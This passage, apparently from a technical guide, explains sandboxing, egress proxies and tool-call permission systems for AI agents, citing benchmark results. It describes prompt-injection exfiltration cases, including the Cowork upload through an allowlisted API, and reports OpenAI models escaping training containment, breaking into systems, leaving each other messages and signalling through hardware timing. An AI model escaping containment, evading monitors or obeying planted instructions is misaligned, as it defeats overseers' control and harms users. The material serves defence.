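The products also differ in what happens when the sandbox doesn't work. If bubblewrap is missing, for example, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, although a setting makes it exit instead. Codex has a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, it refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the profile. Refusing is safer because nobody is there to read a warning when an agent runs unattended.

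Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in containers on OpenAI's servers and applies least privilege by reducing access after setup. The setup phase can use the network and any stored secrets to install what the project needs. Before the agent starts, Codex removes the secrets, so an instruction planted in the repository can't make the agent leak them. It also disconnects the network by default.

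### Reading and writing

Coding agents usually have much wider permission to read than to write. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole disk, according to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026. Zed's default is similar. In the failing-test example, any code in the test run could read the credential file, and only the network restriction would keep the contents from leaving the machine. That restriction is incomplete, because a command's output goes back to the model, and Anthropic notes that a sandbox doesn't change what the agent sends to the company that runs the model.

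A developer can close this gap with a read rule. In Codex, a profile for the failing test could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "fix-test"

[permissions.fix-test]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.fix-test.filesystem]
glob_scan_max_depth = 3
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.fix-test.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The profile builds on the standard one for editing a project. It denies access to the whole disk, then restores read access to the system files that common tools need, and finally blocks `.env` files. The project folder remains writable because a rule for a specific folder overrides a broader one. If two rules cover exactly the same path, "deny" overrides "write", which overrides "read".

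On Linux, Codex looks for those `.env` files before the sandbox starts and searches only to the depth that the profile sets, here three levels. Deeper files would remain readable. Anthropic's sandbox software has a similar limitation on Linux. It lists the files to protect once, at launch, so it may miss a repository that the agent creates later. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens and covers new files too.

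Write access usually includes creating, renaming and deleting files. Cowork separates out deletion by offering three modes for a shared folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deleting. The third lets an agent add documents to a folder without deleting any, though it can still damage the contents of existing ones. Landlock divides access further, with separate rights for writing to a file and emptying it. Because a process can empty a file without the right to write to it, Salaün recommends granting or refusing the two rights together.

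### Checking where a path leads

A rule about a folder is only as good as the method for deciding whether a file is in it. Suppose a harness lets an agent read anything in `/repo`, and the agent asks for `/repo/exports/latest`. The path begins with `/repo`, so a check that only compares text accepts it. But if `latest` is a symbolic link to a payroll folder elsewhere on the disk, the agent receives the payroll data. The UT Austin slides use this example to show that the check has to come after following the link:

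```python
from pathlib import Path

def path_inside(allowed_folder, requested):
    folder = Path(allowed_folder).resolve()
    target = (folder / requested).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(folder):
        raise PermissionError("outside the allowed folder")
    return target
```

The `resolve` function follows every link and works out any `..`, which means "the folder above". The code also resolves the allowed folder, because that can be a link too, and then compares the two real locations. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so a rule has to use `/private/tmp`. Anthropic also advises resolving links before checking paths in the folders that users share with Cowork.

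Another program could still replace a folder with a link in the short time between checking a path and opening it. Seccomp's designers avoided the same kind of gap by not letting filters look up file names. On Linux, Zed closes the gap by opening the approved file or folder and keeping it open. The open handle refers to the object itself, so later changes to the path don't affect it. Zed can't guarantee this for files on a Windows drive accessed through Windows Subsystem for Linux. Its developers found no way to exploit the weakness in testing, but they warn users about it.

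Bubblewrap can solve the problem with a sandbox that contains only the repository and some system folders, so a link to the credential file leads nowhere. A sandbox that makes the whole disk readable, as Claude Code's does by default, doesn't give this protection.

### Settings that took effect too early

Some project files contain instructions for the harness. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can define hooks, which made the tool's start-up flaw dangerous. A developer who downloaded a stranger's repository just to review a proposed change could trigger its hook before answering the trust question. The sandbox does not prevent this, because hooks run outside it.

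Anthropic received two more reports of the same kind and fixed all three flaws by having Claude Code wait for the user's answer. It now advises developers of similar tools to be as cautious about opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same machine as they would be about a request from the internet.

Accepting a folder also shouldn't let its files change the sandbox policy. Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn off file isolation, and accepts that change only from the user or an administrator. Until version 2.1.285, however, a project could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned them off.

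### Design rules

In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues reported that trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files that an agent has written inside it. The developer's editor, version-control tool and shell all read project files, usually with the developer's full access. Limiting writes to the project folder is therefore not enough to confine the agent.

The first precaution is to make the riskiest files read-only, even inside a writable project. Codex does this for its own settings folders and for the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history and Git's settings. Anthropic's sandbox software protects Git hooks, agent commands and shell startup files. Zed is stricter about Git's data and keeps it read-only for sandboxed commands even if the user approves writing everywhere else.

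No such list can be complete, because other programs also run build scripts and package settings, which an agent often has a good reason to edit. Where possible, programs that process the project should run under the same restrictions as the agent. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends putting all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox software, so that hooks and MCP servers are inside too. Developers should review the agent's changes before running the project or opening it with tools outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues suggest recording which files came from the agent, and this record would make the review easier.

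Sandboxes should block access to powerful local services unless the task needs it. Zed blocks sandboxed commands from opening local sockets, and Codex does the same by default. On Linux, Claude Code does so only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

The program that sets up the sandbox shouldn't have special privileges either. Some versions of bubblewrap run with administrator rights, and Zed doesn't use those versions because the model can influence the arguments bubblewrap receives.

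Users should test the sandbox before relying on it. The UT Austin course has students ask Codex to write a file outside the permitted folders, refuse the approval request, and confirm that no file appears. In Claude Code, the user has to ask Claude to run the test command, because a command the user types directly usually runs outside the sandbox and would succeed even if the sandbox were working.

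## Denying network access by default

Exfiltration means sending data to someone who should not have it. To do this, code in the sandbox has to read the data and then get it off the machine. File rules can block the reading, and network rules can block the sending. A sandboxed coding agent can usually read much more of the disk than it can change, so preventing exfiltration often depends on the network rules.

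### Why each limit needs the other

An agent with open network access could leak any file it can read. Hiding the credential file helps, but an agent fixing a test still needs the repository, which may contain customer records or unreleased code. Open network access also lets the agent download and run programs that nobody has checked.

An agent without network access can still reach the network indirectly if it can write anywhere on the disk, because a trusted program outside the sandbox may later act on what the agent wrote, using the user's normal network access. Blocking network access therefore also requires limiting where the agent can write.

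In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude Code could both read a cloud credential file and send it to an unknown server, so a prompt that an employee was tricked into giving it leaked the file in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt told Claude to encode the file's contents before sending them, which could have hidden the key from software that scans outgoing text for keys. Encoding does not get around a rule that blocks connections to unknown servers or one that blocks access to the file. Anthropic concluded that only limits of this kind would have stopped the leak.

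The prompt was still a hazard after the exercise. Staff shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive piece of text, called a canary string, to the thread to alert them if an agent picked up the prompt.

### One request through a proxy

The strictest network rule is to allow no network access, and many tasks can run that way. The failing test needs version information from the package registry, so its sandbox has to let some traffic out. The usual solution is an egress proxy, a program that makes approved connections on behalf of the code in the sandbox.

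The sandbox starts with a private network that has no outside connection, like the one in the bubblewrap command, plus a single opening to the proxy. The harness puts the proxy's address in an environment variable, where most programs that use the web look for it.

To get the version information, the test script sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org` on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The proxy compares the host and port with its allowlist and finds a match. It then looks up the registry's IP address, opens a connection and passes data between the script and the registry.

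Suppose the planted text in the repository now leads the agent to contact an attacker's server. The agent's program makes the same kind of request, the proxy finds no match, and the program gets an error. The proxy records both decisions, perhaps like this:

```text
14:02:11  ALLOW  registry.npmjs.org:443   rule: package-registry
14:02:13  DENY   files.example.net:443    no matching rule
```

The lack of a direct route is essential because any program can ignore the environment variable and try to connect by itself. That attempt fails in this sandbox, but it would bypass the proxy if the sandbox had an ordinary network connection.

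Name lookups need the same treatment. Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to turn a name such as `registry.npmjs.org` into a numerical address, and each lookup is a message to another computer. If the sandbox can send lookups to the outside world, code inside it can use them to send information out. It is safer to have the proxy check the name and then do the lookup.

Developers can use refused requests in the log to find destinations that a legitimate task needs but cannot reach, although someone still has to decide whether a request came from the task or from an attacker. Permitted requests are harder to learn from. Anthropic points out that if a planted instruction makes an agent send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

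### What a proxy sees in encrypted traffic

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The sandboxed program and the server agree on encryption keys that the proxy doesn't have, so the proxy can't distinguish a program reading a list of library versions from one uploading customer records. It can still identify the host, because the program had to name it, and measure how much data passes and when.

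The host name a program gives to the proxy doesn't always determine which site the program reaches, because many sites share servers on large hosting services.

A proxy can inspect more of the traffic if it decrypts it (TLS termination). The sandbox's developer first installs a certificate that makes programs inside the sandbox accept the proxy in place of the real server. A program then sets up its encrypted connection with the proxy, which decrypts the request, checks it and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

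| Part of the request | Without decryption | With decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Host and port | Visible, as named by the program | Visible |
| Amount and timing of data | Visible | Visible |
| Method (such as read or write) and path | Hidden | Visible |
| Password or key attached | Hidden | Visible |
| Content | Hidden | Visible, unless the sender encoded or encrypted it separately |

Some programs accept only the server's own certificate, so they stop working when a proxy decrypts their traffic. The proxy also handles every password and document that passes through it, so a bug in it can do more harm than a bug in a proxy that only compares host names.

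A proxy that can see a web request's method can permit GET, which normally only retrieves something, and refuse POST and DELETE, which can change or remove things. A GET-only rule helps protect data on the service, but code in the sandbox can still leak data by putting it in the web address. Deno's imports could leak information this way before they were restricted to trusted hosts. An attacker can read any request that reaches their own server, so a GET-only rule is no reason to approve an unfamiliar host.

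### A destination for each program

An ordinary allowlist applies to every program in the sandbox, so if the test runner may contact the registry, any other program the agent starts may too. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, has a narrower rule.

According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* (2026), OpenShell denies every outgoing connection unless it matches a block in the policy. Each block lists destinations and the program files that may contact them, and a connection must match both a destination and a program file in the same block. If one block lets Git contact a code-hosting site and another lets the test runner contact a registry, Git still can't contact the registry. With three programs that each need a different destination, OpenShell permits three combinations of program and destination, whereas a shared allowlist permits nine.

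Restricting network access by program as well as by host helps when text planted by an attacker tells an agent to send a file with a general-purpose download tool. No policy block lists the tool, so it can't connect even to an approved host.

A rule that approves programs by file helps less when the approved program runs other code. In the failing-test example, the approved program would be Deno, which may run the project's tests, its libraries and any script the agent has just written. The rule can't distinguish between them. Code that can replace the approved file may also get around the rule, as with Deno's permission to run a single named program.

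For web services, OpenShell can also decrypt requests and check their method and path. Administrators can change the network policy without restarting the sandbox, so NVIDIA suggests starting with very little access and using the log of refused connections to decide what to add. NVIDIA's product description includes no test results.

### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Some tasks need a password or key. To comment on a GitLab issue, for instance, an agent has to show that it is acting for the user. The simplest method is to put the user's access key in an environment variable in the sandbox, but then any code running there can read it.

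A proxy that decrypts traffic can keep the key outside the sandbox, which receives a meaningless placeholder instead. When the agent sends its comment, the proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. The agent receives GitLab's response without ever having the key. Deno Sandbox similarly adds real keys only to requests for approved hosts.

If the agent follows a planted instruction to collect every secret it can find, it gets a placeholder that works nowhere else. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the instruction as hostile.

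The agent can still use the key through the proxy. If the key allows its holder to delete projects, a planted instruction could lead the agent to request a deletion, and the proxy would attach the key as usual. The proxy would then be a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. To prevent this, the key should have few permissions, and the proxy should attach it only to the kinds of request that the task needs. Restricting the arguments of the agent's tool calls is another way to prevent such misuse.

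Claude Cowork keeps the user's login credentials outside its virtual machine. The virtual machine instead gets a token with reduced permissions that is valid only for a single session. Revoking the token leaves the user's login intact.

### Data that left through an approved address

Cowork also had the more instructive of Anthropic's two failures. Its allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`, the address programs use to reach Anthropic's services, because Cowork can't work without it. Someone outside the company reported that an attacker could use this address to steal files.

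The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist.

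The virtual machine had worked as intended and connected only to approved servers. But the designers had treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations and assumed that any request to a safe destination was safe. By approving Anthropic's own address, they had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a grant of every function available at that address.

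Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session's token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

This check had to be on the user's side. A request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request to Anthropic's servers, and the attacker's key was valid. Only the virtual machine contains the information needed to determine whether the key belongs to the session. The disadvantage of putting the proxy inside the virtual machine is that code that took over the guest operating system might be able to interfere with it.

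The same reasoning applies to the package registry in the failing-test example, because developers also publish libraries there. If a rule permits every request to the registry, an agent could publish the repository's contents under an attacker's account. Allowing only downloads would prevent this, as would a proxy that removes any credential the program supplies. File storage and code-hosting sites raise the same problem, since anyone can open an account on them.

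Tying requests to the right account doesn't prevent every leak. An agent with permission to comment on a public GitLab issue can use the correct account and an approved function to post private data there.

### OpenAI takes its training offline

OpenAI has had to contain models still in training, which may be very capable and may not have finished safety training. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

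日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents also left messages for each other as files on this service. Many sandboxes need a package service, but this one was part of the network boundary because it accepted files from the sandboxes and had a route to the internet.

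In August, OpenAI described its repairs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed new network controls so that taking over one task or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

A second failure followed on September 20. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent training on a web search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. A gap in the DNS filtering let it reach the live internet, where it used a public chatbot. OpenAI explained that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe enough, rested on two assumptions: the live internet was out of the model's reach, and monitoring would catch the model if it got there anyway. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did flag the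 agent's behaviour within 15 minutes.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. On October 23, it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened containment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that all training of OpenAI's most advanced models now uses a stored copy of the web. OpenAI intends to keep this rule until it has better safeguards. Anthropic had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

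The September task was already supposed to be offline, so deciding to train offline would not have prevented that failure by itself. Much depends on how well the network enforces the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, presents offline training as part of a plan with several defences. 日本時事新聞 lists three layers of isolation: sandboxes that restrict what a model can do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

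OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its strongest models attack it, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents combined several bugs to escape from small virtual machines. Others sent hidden signals between separate machines by affecting the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI contributed fixes to gVisor, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects, and began monitoring for these signals.

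These results qualify Anthropic's experience that established isolation software had been dependable. Such software may still be the best choice, but a capable model with enough computing power can find flaws in it that years of use did not reveal. Constantin reports that OpenAI's agents found no easy way out that the company's monitors would miss, though the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. The isolation is also incomplete, because tests need some outside connections to run and to let people watch them.

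### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI also built a way to stop an agent that gets past a boundary. An agent needs its model for every new decision, so cutting off the model keeps the agent from choosing further actions, even if the sandbox would allow them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

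凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how monitoring software examines the model's reasoning and actions and can raise an alert or pause the job itself, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each of their programs.

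The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks. Until the stored result expires, a job can keep using a permission that OpenAI has already withdrawn. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

Control Room also denies by default. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models until the service returns. This could interrupt a great deal of legitimate research, but it means disabling Control Room doesn't free an agent from its restrictions. OpenAI is extending this rule to its other research jobs, which Control Room already tracks.

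The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, and deciding to give that order can take much longer. In September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Its August rules for the most serious alerts had called for a pause if staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

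## Permission rules for individual tool calls

File rules and lists of permitted hosts can't distinguish an email the user asked for from one that leaks the user's data. An agent that manages a user's email needs permission to send messages. Whether it sends a colleague the summary that the user requested or follows a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the same program contacts the same mail service with the user's credential. Even if a proxy decrypts the traffic, both are valid requests to send an email.

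A tool call such as `send_email(to="dana@example.com", body="...")` has a name, which identifies the kind of action, and arguments, which give its details. A permission rule can use both, for example by allowing `send_email` only when the recipient is `dana@example.com`.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews where developers can put a permission check. It finds that moving the check from the model toward the service that carries out the action makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information about the task, often only the credential. The paper recommends using several layers, including a sandbox.

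An agent can bypass permission checks without any attacker involved. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls on a separate computer, out of the agent's reach. In tests with two agent harnesses whose own shell, file and web tools were still enabled, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway, which is a failure of complete mediation. Developers can prevent this by disabling the overlapping tools, or by making the gateway the agent's only network exit and keeping all keys on the gateway's side.

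### Hiding, blocking, restricting and trimming

Developers can limit a tool in four ways, which leave different things open.

| Restriction | Example | What an attacker can still misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the tool | `send_email` is missing from the model's list of tools | Every tool on the list |
| Blocking the call | The model can request `send_email`, but the enforcement point refuses | Every permitted tool, with any arguments |
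| Restricting an argument | `send_email` works only for messages to Dana | The content of messages to Dana |
| Limiting returned data | The tool that reads invoices returns only the number, supplier and total | Whatever the tool still returns |

Hiding a tool from the model reduces mistakes as well as attacks, because the model chooses from a shorter list. The harness must still reject calls to hidden tools, since a model can produce the name of a tool that isn't on its list.

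*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised it. For example, `send_email` appears only after a check has confirmed the recipient. Iyer and Babu compared this with a simpler method, which shows any tool that would move the task forward, by running 240 simulated attacks on each of seven models. Every model made the risky call in 25% of attacks under the simpler method and in none under theirs. With their method, the models still completed all the tasks that required a risky tool.

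Iyer and Babu's test produced the identical 25% because 20 of its 80 tasks offered a risky shortcut. The experiment therefore supports the principle that a model can't use a tool it can't reach, but it doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed. The protection also fails if an attacker's text can set the authorisation, and nothing checks a tool's arguments once the tool is visible.

Permission rules can also limit what a tool call returns to the agent. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork through proxies that can use a small, fast classifier to inspect each result before it reaches the model. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a similar proxy that handles both the call and its result. A classifier can miss a planted instruction, so returning only a few fixed fields is safer when the task allows it.

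In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested fixed fields on a team of agents that pays a company's invoices. One agent read suppliers' emails and passed information to the others. A malicious email contained an instruction for any AI assistant to change a supplier's bank details, and the team followed it in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, none of the planted text reached an agent and no bank details changed. This wouldn't work for a task such as summarising a customer's complaint, where the agent needs the text itself.

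*Trident* (2026) presents a system for tasks in between. One model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A second model plans the work and receives only answers from a fixed set, such as yes or no, and sealed references to longer text. It can put a sealed reference in the body of an email without reading the text. The system also limits how many fixed-set answers an attacker can influence. Refusals have a separate limit, because an attacker who can make a call fail can use the failure to steer the plan.

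### How far tool names go: the seL4 experiment

Alhindi also measured what happens when the enforcement point checks only which tools an agent may use, but does so as reliably as possible. The check is in seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. For certain configurations, seL4's developers have machine-checked proofs that the code matches its specification and isolates programs from one another.

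Each agent and each tool runs in its own isolated compartment. An agent can call a tool only through a channel that the system's designer created before start-up, and the kernel blocks everything else. These channels are capabilities of the kind Hardy proposed. A tool with several functions has a separate channel for each, so one agent can be allowed only to approve payments and another only to make them.

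For the attacks, Alhindi used AgentDojo, the most common benchmark for prompt injection in agents that use tools. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) describes has 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. AgentDojo scores the task and the goal separately, because an agent can do both in the same run, for example by paying the user's bill and also sending money to the attacker. Attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal, and utility is the share in which it completed the user's task.

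The experiment used the banking and Slack tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent had channels either for every function or only for the functions in AgentDojo's solution to the task. The prompt listed every function in both cases, so the only difference was what the kernel allowed. Alhindi ran each case three times.

| | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
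| Attacks that succeeded (249 cases) | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed under attack (249 cases) | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack (37 tasks) | 68% | 58% |

Neither drop in completed tasks was statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real loss, and a ten-point loss would matter to users. Some tasks may have failed because the model tried to call a function that the task didn't need and the kernel blocked the call.

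Part of the 7% comes from the model ignoring some planted instructions. To remove that factor, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker needed. With all functions available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With only the task's functions available, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248, or 73%. The other 27% needed only functions that the user's task also required.

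About half of the successful attacks on the restricted model used `send_money`. The agent had that function to pay a bill, but it paid the attacker instead. No rule about tool names can prevent this, however reliable the kernel. Real deployments would probably also grant more functions than this test did, because nobody has a reference solution in advance. The prototype demonstrates the design, but it ran on simulated hardware in a configuration that the proofs don't cover.

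### Rules on arguments: Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks the arguments too. Progent sits between the agent and its tools. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the arguments, and a fallback for refused calls. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. In simplified form, rules for an agent that pays the rent might be:

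```text
allow   send_money       when recipient in ["landlord-account"] and amount <= 900
allow   get_balance
forbid  update_password
```

When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and tests the "forbid" rules first. If none matches, it tests the "allow" rules. If none of those matches either, it refuses the call (default-deny). A payment to any other account fails under these rules, as does a payment of 901 to the landlord.

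The fallback can end the run, prompt the user, or return an error. By default, Progent returns an error containing the reason, the user's original task, and an instruction to try something else. If a planted instruction has diverted the agent, the error reminds it of that task.

An organisation can add fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these before the task's own rules, so a task can't allow something the organisation forbids. *Agentao* (2026) uses similar layers, with the strictest safety checks first, and can also ask the user instead of allowing or denying a call.

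Checks like these take almost no time. Kodathala's gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, while the model calls took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. Having another language model judge each call is much slower. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns a company's written policies into automatic checks, compares this method with having a model read the conversation before every call that changes something. The model-based check made simulated airline conversations take 74% longer on average. However, automatic checks enforce a badly written rule exactly as written.

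### An email task, step by step

Shi and colleagues illustrate Progent with a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email titled "TODOs for the week". No one can tell from the request which tools the agent will need. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email.

| Step | Tool call | Outcome | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for Alice's email | It asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Adds reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages, if approved |
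| 2 | Look up the user's Slack details | The user's Slack name is `alice` | Limits Slack messages to `alice`, automatically |
| 3 | Read the 20 latest emails | One contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | No change, unless someone approves one |
| 4 | Send the inbox to the outsider | Progent refuses, because no rule allows `send_email` | None |
| 5 | Send the summary to `alice` on Slack | Progent allows it | None |

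In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. *ToolFence* (2026) also derives its permissions from the user's request at this stage. But a fixed policy would stop the email task after the first step, so Progent's model can propose updates during the task.

After each tool call, the model first decides whether the call could justify a new policy. It doesn't see the call's result at this stage, so text planted there can't influence the decision. If the model decides that it could, it reads the result and writes a proposal. It is then as exposed to planted instructions as the agent is. In step 3, such instructions might lead it to propose a rule that allows `send_email`.

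### Separating narrowing from expansion

Progent handles this risk by treating updates that remove permissions differently from updates that add them. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other update is an expansion.

Progent checks whether a policy update would allow any new calls by using Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Listing every possible call is impossible because an argument such as the text of an email can take endless values. A policy allows a call if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy allows but the old one does not. If none exist, the update is a narrowing, and Progent applies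 it automatically. If some do, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

In step 2, changing the permitted Slack recipient from anyone to `alice` is a narrowing. Changing it from `alice` to `bob` would be an expansion, even though the policy would still permit only one recipient, because it would newly allow messages to `bob`.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Between one approved expansion and the next, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink:

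A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

This guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes the updates, because the solver doesn't use the model's reasons. It doesn't cover the first policy, which may already be too broad, or limit what an approver may add. If the approver accepts every request, the set of allowed calls can grow without limit, and the only remaining protection is the policy-writing model's ability to recognise planted instructions. The approver, whether a person or an automatic rule, is therefore part of the enforcement point.

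### Progent's results with GPT-4o

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent and five styles of attack. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that utility stayed about the same on both.

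In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request to expand permissions, to represent a careless user. The results are impressive for a worst case, but monotonic confinement contributed nothing to them because nobody refused a request. The low attack success rates came from default deny and from GPT-4o usually writing sensible policies. Three kinds of attack on the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly.

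On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task. Allowing updates lowered that rate even when approval was automatic, because many updates narrowed the policy. Refusing all expansions was the most secure automatic setting. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval, but *Trident* reports 1.06 to 1.62 approval requests per attacked run for Progent on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. AgentDojo tasks take about 3.5 steps on average, so a 6% rate should produce far less than one request per run. The two groups used different models and may have counted different things. Until someone explains the gap, about one request per task is the safer assumption.

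The remaining attacks on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Rules written by hand by someone who knew which tools to trust stopped them all. Shi and colleagues also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. The user asked the agent to book a hotel, so those attacks stay within the task's permissions, and Progent isn't designed to stop them.

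### Other models and less predictable tasks

*Trident* includes a new test of Progent on four models, again with automatic approval. Each cell gives the figure for the undefended agent first, then the figure with Progent.

| Model on AgentDojo | Attack success | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% → 4.6% | 82.5% → 76.3% | 56.9% → 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.8% → 4.4% | 68.0% → 69.1% | 53.9% → 61.6% |
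| Gemma 4 31B | 16.2% → 2.2% | 92.8% → 85.6% | 88.1% → 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 83.5% | 86.8% → 85.1% |

For the two most vulnerable models, Progent prevented most attacks and helped the agent complete more of its legitimate tasks while under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack without Progent, so adding it only made the agent fail a few more tasks.

AgentDojo favours systems that write rules in advance, because most of its tasks make the necessary steps clear from the start. For example, "Pay this bill" means reading a file and sending money. *Trident* introduces a benchmark of 45 tasks, nearly all of which leave part of the plan to a document or message that the attacker has altered. On this benchmark, attacks on Progent with automatic approval succeeded between 7.0% and 41.8% of the time, depending on the model. When a simulated user rejected every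 approval request that showed the attacker's call, between 5.8% and 11.9% of attacks still succeeded, because some harmful calls ran without any such request.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands. The agent has about 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, needs about seven steps per task, and has to follow some legitimate instructions it finds along the way. With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but also cut utility without an attack from 53% to 7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility fell from 52% to 25%. Li and colleagues explain that the policy-writing model made mistakes with so many tools, which accumulated until Progent blocked almost everything useful.

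The two benchmarks show a weakness in the model-written policies rather than in the checking of arguments. If the necessary permissions depend on untrusted text, the policy-writing model can grant too much or too little. Hand-written rules avoid these errors, but someone has to write them for each kind of task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against Progent with hand-written rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that utility under attack was about 60% on banking tasks and 89% on office tasks.

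### When the model already resists

It is unclear whether these rules are still worth using with newer models. In July 2026, Kodathala tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 pairs of task and attack in each condition. No attack succeeded against either model, whether it had no defence or the gateway checked its calls. With spotlighting, a defence that marks the text returned by tools as untrusted, two of the 20 attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash, but the sample is too small to show that spotlighting makes attacks more likely to succeed.

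The gateway's main rule in this test was a strict list of approved payees. The rule blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, which lowered utility without an attack from 100% to 80% for both models. Since one payment caused the whole drop, the test must have included very few ordinary tasks, and the 20-point figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice. Still, people do pay new companies, and a strict list would block those payments.

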